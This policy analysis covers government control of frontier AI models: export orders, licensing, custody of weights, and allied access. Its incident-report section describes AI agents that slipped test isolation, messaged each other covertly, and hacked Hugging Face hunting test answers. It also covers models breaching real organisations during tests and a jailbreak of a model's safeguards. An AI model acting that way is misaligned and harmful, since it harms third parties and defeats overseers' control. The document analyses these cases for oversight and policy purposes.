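Lutnick justified the order in his letter of 12 June by saying officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The government issued the order after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The administration told Axios that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns.

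Amazon supplies Anthropic with computing capacity but also sells its own AI models, so it had reasons both to protect and to hinder Anthropic. Kessler declined to confirm a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He told the House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call".

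Anthropic objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It described the technique as asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, and said the flaws the model found were minor and already known. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic then gave the same task to other models. At least eight could write the same demonstration, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. If that is right, the order withheld only what foreign intelligence services could get elsewhere. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. But more than 80 outside security executives and experts supported it in an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export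 Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

A better defence of the order starts from the fact that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5, the public version, has the same abilities behind safeguards. Anthropic never claimed those safeguards were perfect, and it expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole range of harmful behaviour. On this view, Amazon's finding was a warning even if it was harmless in itself.

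Anthropic replied that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases across the industry if the same standard applied to every developer. The reply is partly convincing, because the risk of a universal jailbreak was no greater on 12 June than on 9 June. If the government had considered that risk too high, it should have said so before the release, since it had been testing the safeguards with Anthropic for weeks.

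The two sides had no agreed scale for judging how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. A licensing authority could use a scale like this, though it would have to consider that the companies it regulates wrote it.

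The government lifted the controls after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on the release of "Mythos, Fable and future models". Anthropic also promised government evaluators early access to some future models and a share of its computing power. These promises resemble the conditions of a licence, but Commerce obtained them in private talks while two of the company's products were restricted.

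### The unpublished framework

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary review of up to 30 days for new models. De Mooy says that a group led by the National Security Agency was to design the review and that the agency's director decides which models the review covers. The order also created a clearinghouse where AI companies and critical infrastructure operators can share information about software flaws.

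The order's clause against any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" amounts to a White House denial that it approves releases. But in a post quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote that his Commerce Department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

The administration finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August but did not publish it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that officials would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that large companies had read it in a preview that open-source developers had largely missed. A coalition of groups from the left and right was asking the administration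 to publish it. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner listed as an open question whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since a developer who knew the exact tests could train a model to pass them. De Mooy accepts this but points out that export rules have long combined secret assessments with public thresholds, such as the key lengths in the encryption controls of the 1990s. She proposes that the government publish the capabilities that trigger a review, set a time limit for the review, and let the developer release the model if time runs out. The government would also have to give written reasons for any restriction and allow an appeal to another authority.

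De Mooy also cites a report that, soon after the order, the administration told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, its main testing body, to stop publishing its assessments. The center's findings on the Chinese model Kimi K3 still became public that summer.

### GPT-5.6 and the case for calling it licensing

OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly reversed the order against Anthropic. It had planned an open launch but, at the government's request, began with a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the models broadly.

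The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation and the left-leaning Center for American Progress both call the controls a licensing regime. The Foundation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the executive order set up an involuntary approval system labeled voluntary. The Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, but Conner also wrote that analysis, so it should not count as separate support for his view in Lawfare.

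The best evidence for their view comes from Kessler, a government official, whom a member of the House committee asked how the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary framework. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that developers already knew about the "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model whose maker stays outside the framework. OpenAI could have refused the request in June, but it had just seen a competitor lose two products in one evening.

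Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully require permits without a statute, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt. That is probably right about a formal requirement, but an informal request is much harder to challenge because the company has agreed to it. Legion's suit ended without a decision, and OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on the government's terms.

By July, the American arrangement had produced prior review, conditions on who could use a model and a sudden withdrawal of permission, which are the main things a licensing authority does. But it lacked the protections licensing gives applicants, such as a published standard, written reasons and an appeal. It is also not licensing in the strict sense for developers who have received no letter from Commerce.

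The choice of trusted partners has drawn the most criticism. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". De Mooy calls the list an industrial policy without accountability, because small companies, researchers and civil society groups have no standing to negotiate a place on it. The Center for American Progress warns that an administration could secretly give its own party early use of a model before an election. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would find it hard to detect.

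### The September accord

The Joint Commitment that six companies signed at the White House in September adds internal checks. Officials met the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed that by the end of 2026 it would form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will monitor its models for unexpected access to other computer systems. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and a committee of the board should aim to have met by then to review compliance.

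These checks address harm by the company that holds the model, which the June order did not. The order kept foreigners from using the models but left Anthropic's American staff free to run them internally for any purpose. The accord's weakness is that the company hires its own auditor and faces no legal penalty for missing a deadline. An auditor who found a serious problem could not stop the company from running the model.

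### Published powers in Europe

The European Union has written its powers into law. Its AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in *Certified Safe*. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It then has to test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights and the buildings that house them. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

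The Commission can now demand documents and evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| | Commerce order, June 2026 | White House framework | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export law, on a disputed reading | Executive order; developers take part voluntarily | Statute |
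| Models covered | Two, named in a letter | Unpublished | General-purpose models; stricter duties above 10^25 FLOP |
| Permission needed before release | Only for use by foreigners | Not formally | No |
| Power to stop a model | Immediate | None of its own, but Commerce can turn to export law | The Commission can request withdrawal and fine a refusal |
| Reasons and appeal | Few details in the letter; limited access to the courts | None published | Preliminary findings, a hearing and review by the EU's courts |

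A developer can release a model in the EU without asking first, so the EU's system is not licensing either. In an emergency, it would probably be slower than the Commerce order. The Commission may start by talking with the developer, and it has to present its findings and hear the developer's reply before imposing a fine. This process is fairer to the company, but a dangerous model could stay in use in the meantime.

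A withdrawal from the European market would be easier to carry out than the June order, because it would depend on where a model is offered rather than on each user's citizenship. But American developers hold most of the weights outside the EU. If one of them left the European market, the Commission could no longer do much about how that developer used its model elsewhere. The Act also exempts systems used only for defence or national security, and most of its duties do not apply to research before a model reaches the market. The Act therefore gives limited protection against harm by the holder of the weights.

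California requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it does not approve models. China comes much closer to licensing by requiring a security assessment and a filing before a company offers the public a chatbot that could influence public opinion.

### Constitutional limits on licensing weights

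If Congress created a licensing system for frontier models, American courts would have to decide whether the First Amendment limits it. These courts have long been hostile to prior restraints, which forbid speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. Requiring a licence to publish weights would be a prior restraint if weights are speech.

The argument that model weights are speech relies on the encryption cases. Courts held that source code can be protected speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. Researchers also study published weights. The opposing argument is that people cannot read weights as they read code, nobody chose the individual numbers to express anything, and most people who download the file want to run it. Vagle's study leaves the question unsettled.

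Even if weights count as speech, the government may be able to regulate what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court held that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order was aimed at the program's function. A court that took the same approach to weights would ask whether the rule served an important interest unrelated to the ideas expressed, and whether it restricted much more speech than necessary. A licence requirement limited to models with proven ability to help make biological weapons would have a good chance of passing, but one that covered every large model might fail.

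Hosted access raises different issues because the holder never publishes its weights. A company could argue that how it trains a model to answer is an editorial choice, and users could claim a right to receive the answers. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated the way social media companies select and arrange posts as expression. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that the answer might change if a company left those decisions to AI.

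Procedure matters as well as scope. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof. In a 1988 case about newspaper boxes in Lakewood, Ohio, it rejected a permit system that gave the mayor unlimited discretion. If these rules applied to models, an unpublished framework with no appeal would probably fail them. The American AI Security Act would do better on timing because it sets the agency a deadline.

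A company can also invoke the First Amendment when the government punishes it for criticism, whether or not weights are speech. Anthropic has done so in a separate dispute with the Defense Department, which had labelled it a risk to the military's supply chain. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that a federal judge in California found the designation was retaliation for the company's public criticism and was not based on a credible threat. The ruling gives developers a reason to want licensing decisions in writing, since a court can compare an agency's stated reasons with its evidence. It does not show that the June order was also retaliation.

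State custody would also raise the issue of compensation. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, as Congress did when it took over nuclear material in 1946. A leading model's weights might be worth many billions of dollars. A licensing law can, within limits, restrict how a company uses its property without the government having to pay, so licensing may be a cheaper way for the government to gain control.

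## Incident reports: harm while the weights stay with their holder

Good security can prevent the theft of a model's weights, but it doesn't stop a customer from misusing the model or the holder from doing harm with it. Both happened at leading American developers between September 2025 and July 2026, and none of the published accounts mentions weights leaving the company.

### Espionage through ordinary accounts

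In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

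The group had accounts, so it did not need to steal the weights. Its operators lied about who they were and why they wanted help. Hosted access gave them much of what stolen weights would have, until Anthropic cut them off.

Anthropic detected the campaign through its own monitoring, but only after the attackers had been at work for some time. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The bans ended the group's use of Claude but may not have ended its presence in the victims' networks. Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access to those networks to other teams for longer operations.

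No American agency licensed Claude or set conditions on who could use it. The police could investigate the hackers but probably couldn't arrest them, because they worked for a foreign state, so stopping the campaign depended on Anthropic's vigilance. A licence could have required every developer to check customers and watch for attacks. Identity checks might not have stopped this group, since an intelligence service can produce convincing false papers.

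The model's contribution is less clear. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. They also relied mostly on existing open-source tools. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites the case while arguing that an operator's skill and the software around a model matter as well as the model. A group with that skill and software could probably switch to an open-weight model a few months behind the frontier.

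### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of how well several models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to a research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that the company never intended to release. It ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without the internet, but they found ways to leave one another messages and get online. From 10 July they used their access to attack Hugging Face in search of answers to the test.

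The agents gained nothing from the attack. Most already had the answer they needed, but wrongly believed the test would also check how they had found it. The test's difficulty also contributed. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Some agents judged the activity unethical and refused to take part.

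Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion into its systems, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. Its security team received an alert about suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to the intrusion the next day.

OpenAI could have acted much sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp what this meant. They fixed the flaws they knew about and restarted the tests, and within days the agents had found new ways out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

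By 19 July the agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI does not say whether they could have copied any weights, but the access shows how a model might become an insider threat that staff vetting cannot address. In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and tightened access to model weights more generally.

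Nobody outside OpenAI had a clear power to halt the tests. The Commerce Department's June directive to Anthropic covered use by foreigners, not an American company's experiments. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cited the incident, but the bill's exemption for structured testing might have covered these tests.

### Anthropic checks its own tests

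Prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic looked for similar behaviour in its own cybersecurity tests. On 30 July it announced that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* identifies the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and dates the earliest incident to April.

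Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that another company's test environment was misconfigured, which left these models a route to the internet without their having to break out. According to Mexico Business News, the models mistakenly believed they were still attacking simulated targets.

Anthropic started its review and suspended all its cyber tests on 23 July, and had found the three incidents by the next day. It told the affected organisations on 27 July. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* reports that two of the three had not noticed the intrusions. Those two might never have learned of them without a competitor's embarrassment.

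Nothing in the disclosures suggests that any weights left Anthropic's custody. Once again, no regulator had clear power to suspend the tests, and Anthropic suspended them voluntarily.

More cases came out in the autumn. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian-language summary of Bloomberg's reporting, describes how Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website. Anthropic considers these cases less serious than the earlier ones. The Trump administration then told AI companies to notify victims and fix such incidents, but it is unclear whether that instruction has legal force.

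### What the reports leave out

Three cases are too few to estimate how often holders or their customers cause harm, and they are cases that companies found and chose to publish. There are certainly others, since the malware catalogue Malpedia attaches 37 labels for suspected groups or campaigns to a misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026. A developer that looks harder will find more, so the company with the most recorded incidents may simply have the best monitoring.

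Anthropic's July disclosure counted 141,006 test runs, six of which were involved in the three incidents (quoted in Willison 2026). That is about one in 23,500. But the total presumably includes many runs in which the model had no route to the internet, so the rate among runs that did have one could be much higher. The figure also doesn't cover training or employees' everyday use of the models. Nobody can calculate even a rough rate for misuse by customers, because nobody knows how many attackers went unnoticed.

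Outside investigators have had to work within limits set by the companies. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that assesses AI models and their risks, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate the Hugging Face attack. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but not the missed warnings in May or most of the week in which the agents moved through OpenAI's own network.

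In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review and did neither, but the reviewers had only the company's internal report as evidence.

A later inquiry by METR had better access but published less of its evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had been made. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) summarises the central finding, that Anthropic is developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that the redactions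 make METR's work harder to check, but said that the details could help others speed up too. That is a fair reason to withhold them from the public, but a weaker reason to withhold them from a regulator with secure files.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to establish which safeguards were active, whether the agents tried to deceive people, and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, so it suggests starting with narrower ones to make the basic facts public sooner.

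All three cases also support custody. Anthropic could ban the spies because they were using its machines. OpenAI could shut down its research model and use the agents' recorded reasoning to reconstruct what they had done, and Anthropic could search months of old test runs in two days. If thousands of strangers had been running copies of these models, no single company could have done any of this. Custody gave the companies records and the ability to shut the models down, but they still had to check the records. OpenAI had been monitoring many training runs, but not the tests in which its agents breached Hugging Face. It calculates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

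### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A holder can also come into conflict with its own government over how a model may be used. In early 2026 the Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic had the weights and wrote the terms of use. The department's authority over military operations did not entitle it to a private company's model on whatever terms it liked.

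In February the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and excluded it from government contracts. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, identifies two legal bases for the designation, one in defence procurement law and one in federal rules on information technology security. Anthropic sued on 9 March, and a federal judge has since found the designation retaliatory.

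The department had a reasonable concern. Elected officials are answerable for how the armed forces fight, and a commander who relies on a hosted model does not want the supplier to switch it off during an operation. Anthropic could reply that "lawful" is a weak safeguard because surveillance law predates software that can read everyone's messages. The department's concern is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but it does not justify blacklisting a company for refusing.

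A private holder's veto over how its model is used protects the public only while its competitors refuse the same work. Anthropic had a veto similar to the British officer's key to the Thor missiles, because the American government could not use Claude for a purpose the company had forbidden without the company's help. But the government had other suppliers. RUSI observes that OpenAI, Google and others stayed largely quiet and pursued their own deals with the national security establishment.

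Grogan argues that a government can escape such disputes by running open-weight models itself. It would then not depend on a supplier's policies or finances, and no company could withdraw the model. This seems right, but the government would give up exclusivity, because its adversaries could download the same weights.

### For and against state custody

Exclusive state custody would give the government both possession of the weights and legal authority over them. This would have advantages even if the government were no wiser than the company. The best argument for it is that a few executives should not decide, without any public mandate, how a country uses something this powerful. A government can also use secret intelligence to judge threats, protect a site with its own security services, and keep a model unused without worrying about revenue.

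The main argument against state custody is that it concentrates power. Governments that want to spy on or repress their citizens have always needed many people to do the work, and those people can refuse, leak or work slowly. Capable AI agents could replace many of them. If the state also held the only frontier models, there would be no outside supplier that could refuse to take part, as Anthropic refused, and journalists and opposition parties would have no comparable tools to detect abuse.

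The history of nuclear weapons is less reassuring about state custody of models than it sounds. Defenders of state custody can answer that democracies have held these weapons for decades without turning them on their own people, but a nuclear bomb is of little use for governing a country, whereas a model that can read messages and run offices is very useful for it.

Private custody also concentrates power. A company's leaders could misuse a model in secret, and voters cannot remove them. However, a company is subject to courts and police it does not control, and several companies now hold models of similar strength. On balance, the danger of concentrated power is a stronger argument against a single state holder than against several private ones, provided the law constrains the companies in practice.

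State custody would not prevent accidents or insider attacks either. The Green Run was a deliberate release from a government plant, and the FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters worked in an army laboratory. Secrecy would make such failures harder to discover. Hugging Face could announce the July intrusion without asking anyone's permission, but a government might have classified it.

Some arrangements fall between private and state custody. RUSI reports that Trump and other officials have favoured taking equity stakes in AI companies, as the government did with the chipmaker Intel. A stake would give the government some influence over the holder, but also a financial interest in the products it is supposed to police.

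### Duties for a state holder

Testing, reporting and audit would still be necessary if a government held the weights. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposes duties and government functions that could be adapted to any holder, including regular interviews with developers' staff, a hotline run by people who understand AI emergencies, auditors stationed inside the company, and drills. These proposals are designed for private developers, and a government holder would need different people in several of the roles.

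Testing needs its own rules, because the July incidents happened during the kind of test that a licensing authority would demand. The rules would have to cover how testers isolate a model, what they monitor and who can stop a run. OpenAI found that adding the setup and instructions from its public ChatGPT product could make a model over a hundred times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure. Testers sometimes need to remove such protections to measure a model's full ability, and they then need stronger barriers around it.

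Government testers have had accidents too. According to Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

Interviews and a hotline address the problem that OpenAI had in May, when one team knew something that its leaders did not. Wasil and colleagues imagine a scenario in which worried employees don't know whom in government to tell. A government employee would face a harder problem, since revealing classified information can be a crime. The law would have to let staff report safely to a named party outside the agency, such as an inspector general or a congressional committee. It would also have to require the agency to notify outside victims, as the administration has now told companies to do.

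Wasil and colleagues suggest modeling AI audits on the resident inspectors who work inside nuclear plants. A government agency that held the weights and appointed its own auditor would have the same conflict of interest as the companies in September's White House accord. It could also classify the auditor's findings, a stronger power than Anthropic's right to redact METR's. The agency's auditors would therefore need security clearances, a right to report to legislators, and access to someone outside the agency who could halt a run. Congress took twenty years to create that kind of separation for nuclear power.

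## Policy record: allied access to frontier models and chips

An allied government whose agencies depend on an American model usually can't even summon the company that holds the weights, as an American regulator can, because the company and the weights are in the United States. Allies have asked the US government and the developers for chips, early access to models, and some assurance that the access will last.

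### The AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US government set out general terms for sharing both chips and weights in the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Under the rule, exporting advanced AI chips to any country would have required a licence unless an exception applied. A law firm's summary, Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*, describes three tiers of countries. Nineteen low-risk destinations could buy chips almost freely, 25 embargoed ones (including China) could get practically none, and the rest could buy up to a limit. A second summary, Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, counts 18 countries in the top tier, probably because it leaves out the United States itself.

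The basic limit for a middle-tier country was 790 million TPP through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100 chips. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 50,000 of them could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months. The limit would have kept a middle-tier country well behind the largest American companies, but its government could still have trained its own large model.

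The top tier included Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and only ten of the European Union's 27 countries. It left out Israel and Poland, although Poland is a NATO member. The European Commission objected on the day of publication that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The division within the EU was also hard to enforce, because goods move between member countries without customs checks.

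The rule also introduced the first American export control on model weights. It covered only closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and exempted any that were less powerful than the best open-weight model. The control would therefore have lapsed for older closed models as open ones improved, which makes sense if the purpose is to protect a lead. Companies based in the United States or a top-tier country could hold controlled weights in most of the world without an individual licence if they met security conditions. Commerce planned to refuse most other applicants.

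Data centres abroad could also apply for a general authorisation to receive chips. In return they had to accept access and security conditions close to those federal agencies set for commercial clouds that hold their most sensitive unclassified data. A company with the broadest authorisation could put no more than 7 percent of its AI computing power in any one middle-tier country. Exporters had 120 days to comply with most of the rule, but BIS (2025), the Commerce bureau for export controls, allowed a year for three paragraphs of the data-centre conditions.

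A government could look up its tier and the conditions that went with it, but none of this gave an ally a right to a model. A developer could still refuse to send its weights to Germany or to sell Germans access to them.

Commerce never tested those conditions. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it said would have stifled innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. Jeffrey Kessler, the bureau's head, instead promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" for trusted countries. Commerce did not formally rescind the rule until the November 2026 chip rule, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

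### Europe's wait for Mythos

On 2 June 2026, the day President Trump signed the order setting up voluntary reviews, Anthropic announced that it would widen access to its Mythos models. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the planned extension of Project Glasswing would add 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Ten days later, the Commerce directive barred all foreigners from access. Many close allies were already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems, according to *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026). Soon after the directive, European leaders met Trump and the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian, but RUSI says they did not discuss it.

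Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and the extension of Glasswing went ahead. The next day Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said the EU looked forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic. In the meantime, the EU could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, a restricted OpenAI model for security work. Regnier added that the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", so Brussels was not offering to relax its AI rules in exchange for access to a model.

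The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gained access to Mythos 5 in September, three months after Anthropic's first partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that Brussels had been negotiating for access. When ENISA gained access, Anthropic had already released the next version, Mythos 5.1, to American organisations only.

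A capability usually takes two to eight months to reach open weights, so ENISA's three-month wait for access used up much of the defenders' head start.

The EU had to negotiate for access even though its AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models. The Act applies to models that a company puts on the European market, and it is doubtful whether a model that Anthropic offers only to selected partners qualifies. RUSI also reports that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. Anthropic may have been more willing to give ENISA access because ENISA cannot fine it under the Act.

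### Britain's testing access

Britain has no major AI developer, but its AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested most leading American models before release under voluntary agreements with the companies. In September, Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model for pre-release testing, the first time it had left the institute out, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model. AISI had still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

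Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

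That reason has some merit, because a model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software will find them in American networks too, and each additional tester could leak the results. But it justifies a delay of days or weeks, not an open-ended refusal. Britain uses much of the same software, so letting American agencies repair their systems first would leave British ones exposed for longer. And if the institute can't test a model, American companies lose one of the few outside bodies able to find the model's flaws.

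The *Telegraph* reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models but named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). It is therefore unclear whether AISI has since received Mythos 5.1.

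Narayan did not claim that the access was secure, telling Bloomberg that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he had lobbied for the reversal and said a summit with King Charles III had helped secure it. Few other allies have a monarch who could help in this way, and even Britain had no published right to access that it could invoke.

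The White House framework is unpublished, so Conner had to leave open whether it contains such a right or rules one out. The executive order behind it lets the American government see a model before other trusted partners, which would put allies second but not exclude them. Allied governments can't plan on access either way. If the framework does exclude them, Britain's access in October was an exception that officials can withdraw. If it doesn't, the September request had no basis in the framework, and officials could make another like it at any time.

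Matthew Ferren, a former Pentagon cyber official, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War* that the restrictions also hurt the United States by undermining its cybersecurity, and that the administration needs a strategy to keep allies' support. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, wants priority access for Australia and the other Five Eyes countries, which share intelligence with the United States (Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*).

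### What allies have to offer

Allies also control hardware that American developers need. Besides the Dutch chip-printing machines, developers rely on Taiwanese factories, which make most of the best AI chips, and South Korean companies, which make much of the memory used with them.

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to coordinate these supplies. The American-led agreement covers AI supply chains and critical minerals, and its founding declaration states shared aims but is not a binding treaty. The EU and several European governments joined in late June 2026, while the directive against Anthropic was still in force. According to Axios, the administration was signing supply deals with Europe while restricting European access to frontier models.

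The European governments therefore joined without a promise of access to models in return. Britain's 1948 uranium bargain had at least brought it some technical information. A Dutch or Taiwanese threat to withhold chip equipment would be far more serious than any Britain could have made then, but carrying it out would also cut those countries off from their best customers and strain the alliance that protects them.

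The United Arab Emirates negotiated over chips instead. In May 2025, days after the administration abandoned the Diffusion Rule, the two governments announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. American companies would operate data centres there, and the Emirates promised to fund facilities at least as large in the United States. That November, the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced processors, subject to security and reporting conditions.

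The Emirates used money and land to obtain many chips, but did not gain a say in the rules. After the June directive, Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios it was "very important that trusted partners and strategic partners are included in the process". He wanted governments to work together to apply similar standards to such technologies, rather than have standards imposed on them.

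### Five ways to share a model

A holder of frontier models or chips can grant an ally one kind of control and keep another, as with nuclear weapons in NATO, though officials often speak of "access" as something an ally either has or lacks. The table compares five possible arrangements. No ally is publicly known to have gone beyond the first with a closed frontier model.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can switch the model off | Who sees the queries | Who could pass the model on |
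|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | The developer | The developer, or Washington by ordering it to | The developer | Only the developer, though users can share answers |
| Hosting on allied soil, with the keys retained | The ally's data centre has an encrypted copy; the developer has the keys | The developer, by withholding the keys; the ally, by closing the site | Whoever runs the servers | The ally, if it can defeat the hardware lock |
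| Transfer under treaty conditions | Both countries | Each country, for its own copy | Each country, for its own use | The ally, in breach of the treaty |
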